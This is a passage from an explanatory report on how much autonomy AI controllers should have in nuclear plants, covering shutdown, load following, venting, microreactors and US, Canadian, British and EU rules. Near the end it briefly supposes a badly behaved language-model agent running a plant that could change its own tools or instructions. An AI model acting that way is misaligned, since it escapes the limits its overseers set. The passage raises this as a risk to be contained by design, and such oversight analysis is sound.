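The level of autonomy for emergency shutdown is the least open to dispute, because a simple comparison with a limit already triggers the shutdown. Some designers might add an AI that predicts trouble and shuts the reactor down earlier. If the AI could only start a shutdown and never block one, a missed prediction would leave the plant no worse off than it would be without the AI. Others would object that false predictions cause needless shutdowns, which carry their own risks. The decision would depend on how many false predictions the AI made in a year of ordinary operation.

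Some plants already adjust their output to demand automatically. Cetiner and Ramuhalli describe the integrated control system in plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox, an American manufacturer. The system coordinates the turbine, feedwater and control rods to meet a target for electrical output, and it can adjust reactor power between 15% and 100%. It uses conventional control, so an AI would have to improve on it to be worth using. Nearly all American reactors run at steady full power, so they would gain little from AI control of output, but a plant that had to balance wind and solar power might gain more.

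One designer might keep the conventional controller and use AI only to plan the day's power changes, which engineers could check in advance. Another might let a learned controller move the rods within tight limits, with the conventional one as a fallback. The Michigan tests provide some support for both designs, since each kind of controller did better in some of them.

For a tube rupture, AI could continuously gather and analyse the readings, show which steam generator seemed to be leaking and list the evidence for and against. The crew would decide whether to isolate that generator. AI could help most in cases like the complex version of this scenario at Halden, where half the crews failed, but its evidence would also be weakest there because the radiation readings would be missing.

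Designers could reasonably disagree about how many possible causes the assistant should suggest. A single suggestion is quick to read but may stop the crew from looking for other causes. A list of three takes longer to read and leaves more of the work to the crew. Some designers would go further and have the system isolate the steam generator automatically when several independent readings agree, leaving only unclear cases to people. That would save time in the easy cases, which crews already handle well, but would give crews less practice for the difficult ones.

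Plant design can also make the diagnosis less urgent. The EPR's designers chose injection pumps that cannot raise the pressure in a leaking steam generator enough to open its safety valves. The crew still has to find the leak, but a slow diagnosis is less likely to release radioactive steam.

Venting is the hardest of the four because it requires deciding whether to release some radioactive material now, perhaps while people are still leaving the area, or wait and risk a much larger release. A program could open a valve at a set pressure, and engineers could test that easily. AI could forecast the pressure and the path of the gas under different winds, but it has no special authority to weigh one town's exposure against another's. Sharma and Pursiainen would keep such decisions with people because the decisions require political, legal and ethical accountability.

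Human control has drawbacks too. At Fukushima Daiichi, workers spent hours on 12 March 2011 trying to vent Unit 1, partly because they waited for confirmation that nearby residents had left and partly because the valves had no power. Some reactor designs include a disc that bursts at a set pressure and vents the containment without electricity or an operator's decision. Whether to put a valve in front of the disc depends on which error the designer thinks is worse, and neither option needs AI. A designer who feared delay would leave the valve out, while one who feared an early release over a populated area would include it.

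### Large plants, microreactors and grid relays

The right level of autonomy for the same task can differ between sites, and Bye argues that it depends largely on the worst-case consequences. An autonomous reactor might be acceptable in a satellite, on the moon or underground in a remote place, but Bye expects normal industrial plants to keep some human oversight. A large reactor near a city contains far more radioactive material than a microreactor, and an evacuation would affect many more people.

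Staffing costs lead to the same conclusion. Suppose that keeping one operator on duty around the clock costs $1 million a year and that reactors run at 90% of capacity. The operator then adds about 13 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant, but about $25 at a five-megawatt microreactor. The large plant would save little by removing the operator and could lose more from a mistake, whereas the microreactor may not be affordable with a full crew.

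A remote site makes some other criteria worse. The communication link may fail when the nearest expert is a day's flight away. Shutting down is a good default for a reactor that cools itself passively, but an Arctic town that depends on the reactor for heat might be in danger within hours. A designer could have the reactor shut down whenever the link fails and require the town to keep diesel generators, or could let the controller continue at fixed power for a day, with no authority to restart after a shutdown. The better choice depends on the reactor, the winter temperature and the diesel supply.

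People let grid relays act on their own because there is no time to intervene. A relay on a high-voltage line can detect a short circuit and tell a breaker to open within a few hundredths of a second. Sharma and Pursiainen accept fully automatic operation for such tasks as long as designers build in safety limits and a fallback. But in August 2003, relays in the United States disconnected heavily loaded lines as if they had short circuits, which helped a local failure grow into a blackout affecting about 50 million people.

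People still control the relays, but in advance. Engineers choose the settings, test them against recorded and simulated faults, and revise them after an incident. Operators decide when to reconnect a line. AI could help with that slower work by searching for settings that perform well in thousands of simulated faults, because engineers would have weeks to check its proposals. Putting a learned model inside the relay would need a much stronger justification, because nobody could correct it before the breaker opened. The model would have to disconnect real faults at least as reliably as a simple rule.

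## What regulators allow and require

A national regulator has to approve whatever level of autonomy designers choose. The main rules don't ban AI from controlling a reactor, but they also don't specify how much evidence would be enough to allow it. American law has recently become more permissive of remote and autonomous operation, mostly for small reactors that stay safe without operator action. Large reactors still need licensed operators in the control room.

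### Law, guidance and research

In the United States, Congress passes laws such as the Atomic Energy Act, and the NRC writes regulations to carry them out. Companies must obey both. The NRC's regulatory guides describe methods that its staff will accept, but a company may use another method if it can justify the choice. Research reports and proposed regulations are not binding, although they often show what future rules will require.

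Other countries have their own regulators. The IAEA publishes standards and advice, but it does not license reactors, and each country decides whether to adopt the standards. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists one of the IAEA's efforts on AI, a working group in a network where utilities, regulators, suppliers and laboratories share experience from operating plants.

### People at the controls

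The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to license every individual who operates a reactor's controls, meaning the equipment that directly changes its reactivity or power. The Part 50 regulations, which most existing American plants follow, require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and a senior operator in the control room.

Operator licensing rules apply to people. Conventional controllers have moved control rods for decades as part of plant designs that the NRC approved, and the agency would presumably treat an AI controller the same way. The AI would not need a licence, but it could not replace the operator who is required to be present.

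Part 50 does not permit load following, as the law firm K&L Gates notes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC defines load following narrowly, as a plant automatically changing its output in response to outside instructions or signals. An operator can enter a new power target and let the controllers carry it out, but a grid company's computer cannot send the target straight to the reactor. Using AI for load following at an existing plant would require an exemption or a rule change, however reliable the AI was.

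### What Part 53 changed

The NRC's newer framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. Companies may use it instead of the older rules. eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) defines automation as any device or system that fully or partly accomplishes a task. This definition covers both float valves and neural networks, and the staffing rules do not distinguish between them.

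The staffing rules depend on whether a plant needs people to limit the harm from an accident. If it does, the NRC examines and licenses each operator individually. If it does not, the plant is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as one that meets the safety criteria without relying on human action. Its operators work under a general licence, so they do not apply to the NRC individually. The company trains and examines them under an NRC-approved programme.

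Even a self-reliant plant must have licensed people continually monitoring its fuelled reactors and someone responsible for the plant at all times. The operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately "from their location", which could allow the control room to be somewhere else. In an emergency, only a licensed person may approve breaking a licence condition to protect the public, so an AI system could recommend doing so but not authorise it.

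Part 53 also requires displays that, unlike the light at Three Mile Island, directly indicate whether relief valves are open or closed. This requirement would help an AI system as much as a crew, because both would depend on the same readings.

Part 53 allows load following if at least one of three safeguards can immediately block an unsafe demand: an automatic protection system with tighter limits than usual, an automated control system, or a licensed operator. Since only one is required, a plant could follow demand without anyone checking each change.

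The text does not appear to stop a company from naming the same AI as both the controller that follows the demand and the system that refuses it. A careful reviewer would object because one false power reading could make both fail, and would probably ask for a separate conventional program with its own sensors.

### The microreactor proposal

A further set of rules, Part 57, would offer a faster licensing route for microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts. The NRC published the proposal on 1 May 2026 as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The agency thinks it could issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application. Eligibility would depend on a design's safety characteristics, such as large margins for heat and for shutting down, rather than on a power limit.

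The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would allow applicants to include features for off-site or autonomous operation. POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors. Limits on working hours, which guard against fatigue, would also cover people who operate important equipment remotely.

One operator can watch ten reactors if the reactors need attention at different times, but a storm or a bad software update could make all ten need it at once. If the reactors can stay safe without intervention, the result would be lost power rather than an accident. The case for letting one person oversee a fleet therefore depends far more on the reactor design than on the operator or the AI.

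The NRC would not require medical examinations for operators of a reactor that needs no operator action to stay within its safety limit, because it does not expect them to perform safety functions. It would still let them depart from the licence in an emergency because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". Bye gives much the same reason for keeping people involved.

An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final Part 57 rule. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order. No final version of Part 57 appears to have come out by early December.

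The rule completed in October lets companies support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. The NRC still makes its own safety judgment. If one of those reactors tested an AI controller, its developer could give the NRC some operating data as well as simulations.

The NRC has also proposed changes to the rules for existing plants in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The current Part 50 requirements stay in force until the NRC completes these changes. The table compares the main rules on operators.

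| | Part 50 | Part 53, self-reliant plant | Proposed Part 57, plant that needs no operator action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force, optional | No final rule found |
| Operator's licence | Individual | General | General |
| Who examines operators | The NRC, or the company with NRC approval | The company, under an approved programme | The company, under an approved programme |
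| Operator's location | Control room | Anywhere that allows monitoring and immediate shutdown, as the text reads | On site or remote |
| Load following | Not permitted | Permitted with a safeguard | Permitted with a safeguard |

### Rules that assume a person will act

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit laboratory, did the analysis, and the report came out in October 2024. The NRC says the report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides.

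The researchers checked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave reviewers enough help to evaluate AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, in eight categories.

One category is "implied manual actions", where a guide implies that a person will do something but doesn't require it. For example, a guide might describe a technician inspecting a pump every month. A program that monitored the pump continuously might work better, but the company could not be sure that the NRC would accept it. The largest category covers guides on periodic testing and monitoring, which have the same problem. Other guides describe how to keep the air in a control room breathable, which would matter less if nobody worked there.

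The regulations themselves contained fewer conflicts, because most require an action without specifying who must complete it. However, some calculations of emergency cooling and of how easily metal fractures must use physics-based models, so a neural network trained only on data would not qualify. Also, only certified professionals may perform certain radiation-safety tasks.

The NRC summarises the analysis by calling its framework "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that need clarification. But a rule can be flexible enough to permit an AI system and still give a reviewer no way to judge whether the system is safe. For example, the analysis found that the guidance was generally insufficient for evaluating calculations made with AI.

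Supporters of the existing rules can reasonably argue that a requirement to keep the fuel cool applies whatever technology is used. A new regulation would also take years to write and might be out of date by the time it took effect. However, reviewers usually gain confidence in software by reading its logic and checking it against a specification. They cannot do this with a learned controller, so a flexible rule leaves each company and reviewer to work out an alternative.

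Dennis reports that an NRC working group considered nine options and ranked both new regulations and making no changes among the less desirable. It preferred new guidance, such as a staff manual or a single guide on AI, and recommended starting with the uses likely to come first. Dennis adds that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

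The working group's position seems right for narrow controllers, whose inputs and outputs engineers can list. It is harder to apply to language-model agents, because reviewers would first need to agree on how to score free-text advice and how many wrong answers to tolerate.

### The joint paper from Britain, Canada and the United States

The fullest joint statement by nuclear regulators is CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). CNSC is the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The paper sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has:

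| | AI informs or advises | AI decides, with or without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | Most freedom to use it | Needs upkeep, and people have less time to respond |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | People must check the output rigorously | The AI must work, or sturdier equipment must contain its failure |

An AI use can be misclassified without anyone noticing. The regulators give the example of a system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor also shuts down more often, which puts extra demands on the protection system. This risk is easy to miss because the turbine is not safety equipment.

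A safety case that followed the paper would need to cover at least these points:

- what the AI does, what people still do, and how they take control and hand it back
- how the AI can fail, and what would happen next
- which independent equipment would contain the failure
- whether the training data represent the conditions in which the AI will work
- how staff will notice if its performance declines, and what they will recheck after retraining
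- how the plant will prevent tampering with the data or the model

Moving a working model to a new place can mean its safety case has to be reviewed again. The regulators give the example of a camera system trained to detect fires in an auxiliary building. If it were moved to a room full of safety equipment, the lighting, the layout and the consequences of a missed fire could all differ, even though the change may seem small.

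The regulators write that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. This is a fair description of language models but seems too pessimistic for the simplest controllers, which developers can run through millions of simulated trials.

Regulators are more willing to accept AI where it takes people out of danger. If a robot handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box, the reduction in workers' radiation doses may justify the risk that the robot damages the box. But regulators expect some failures to be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

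The paper is neither law nor guidance, and approval in one of the three countries does not carry over to the others. Their legal systems also differ. Canada certifies individual reactor operators, and the United States licenses them. Britain licenses the site, and the company that holds the licence appoints competent people and shows that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A British company that wanted fewer operators would therefore have to defend its safety case, while an American one might first need an exemption from a staffing rule.

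### The European Union's AI Act

National regulators license nuclear plants in the EU, but the AI Act adds its own requirements. The Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A search tool for old event reports would probably fall outside this category, as would a system used only for cybersecurity.

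It is less clear whether a reactor's AI controller would count. The Act defines a safety component partly as a component whose failure endangers people or property, which could include the controller. But its introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as equipment that protects a system without being necessary for it to function. A reactor may need its controller to run. A cautious company would assume the controller is high-risk.

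People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state. Stopping a reactor's AI controller does not make the reactor safe unless something else takes over, so in practice the plant would need a fallback controller or an automatic shutdown to meet this requirement.

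The Act matches human oversight to the risk and the level of autonomy, and does not require a person to approve every action. For critical infrastructure, the supplier generally assesses its own compliance without an outside body, so the national nuclear regulator would remain the more demanding reviewer.

As originally passed, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. On either timetable, a supplier planning to install a new controller in 2028 should prepare to comply.

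### Two international documents on AI and safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, addresses a gap in the nuclear rules by covering AI in functions that keep equipment safe. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. A small learned controller might fit the second class, while a language-model agent with wide access would probably belong in the third.

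ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, covers human control of AI systems, including how people observe a system's state, move it to another state, and transfer control between it and themselves. Designers face these questions when they plan how an AI controller will hand over to a crew at the edge of its operating envelope.

Neither document is binding unless a regulator or a contract makes it so. The NRC's working group ranked relying on general AI standards among its less desirable options, and the Southwest Research Institute found that existing standards offered little practical guidance.

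### Should a reactor run without people?

The economic argument for autonomy is strongest for very small reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* warns that operator requirements designed for large plants can become a main cost for smaller or more autonomous ones. If an operator adds about $25 per megawatt-hour to the cost of power from a five-megawatt reactor, sharing that operator among ten such reactors would reduce the added cost to $2.50. Most of the saving is therefore possible without removing people altogether.

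Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. They reason that the risk to people grows as people give up control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed a large Soviet missile attack and people checked other sources before deciding whether to respond.

The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with agents that can write and run their own code. A fixed program that turns control drums within set limits could operate a microreactor without people, and CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that autonomy does not require AI. The two sides would still disagree about letting a language-model agent run a plant if it could also change its own tools or instructions. No current reactor proposal seems to need an agent with that much freedom.

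A supporter of autonomous microreactors could reply that even a badly behaved agent would do little harm if the reactor cools itself and contains little radioactive material. This argument for leaving reactors unattended depends heavily on the eligibility rules in Part 57, which would allow reactors inside population centres. It fails if those rules admit a reactor that can seriously harm people nearby. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, which is sympathetic to the proposal, acknowledges that the entry criteria and the assumptions behind autonomous operation will determine whether it works.

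### One microreactor's route to approval

Suppose a company wants to build a five-megawatt reactor for a remote town in Alaska. A controller trained with machine learning would turn the control drums to follow the town's demand. The reactor would cool itself without pumps and have a separate protection system, and operators in Anchorage would monitor it along with three other reactors.

1. The company chooses Part 53, because it cannot yet rely on Part 57. It meets the NRC before applying, since there is no checklist for AI. Dennis says that early meetings and shared drafts have helped in other cases.
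2. It shows that the plant can limit any accident in its safety analysis without an operator. The evidence concerns the fuel, the cooling and the protection system, and the AI contributes nothing to it. If the design fails this test, the company needs individually licensed operators and a separate analysis of how many.
3. It assigns each function. The protection system shuts the reactor down, passive cooling removes the heat, and the AI only follows demand. The NRC's main question about the AI then becomes whether it could interfere with the other two.
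4. It adds a conventional program that refuses any demand outside fixed limits, to satisfy the rule on load following.
5. It submits a staffing plan. The operators must be able to monitor the reactor, send repair staff promptly and shut the reactor down from Anchorage. They also need an engineer to consult when the procedures do not cover a problem.
6. It shows that an attacker who reached the AI could not also disable the protection system.

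The fifth step may be the hardest. If the satellite link fails, the operators in Anchorage can neither monitor the reactor nor shut it down, and an automatic shutdown could leave the town without heat. A second link by a different route would make a loss of contact less likely. Stationing a licensed operator in the town would solve the problem, but the company was trying to avoid that expense.

Selling the same reactor in Britain or Canada would require a new safety assessment in each country. In the EU it would need a national nuclear licence, and the supplier would have to decide whether the AI Act applied to the controller.

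Approval would cover the version of the controller the company had tested. If the company retrained the controller after the first winter, it would have to evaluate the new version as a change to the plant and might need the NRC's permission to install it. American medical regulators already let manufacturers seek advance approval for a plan that describes future changes to an AI device and the tests each change must pass. The company could propose a similar plan that kept the drum speed, the refusal program and the protection system fixed, so that retraining could change only how the controller behaved within those limits.
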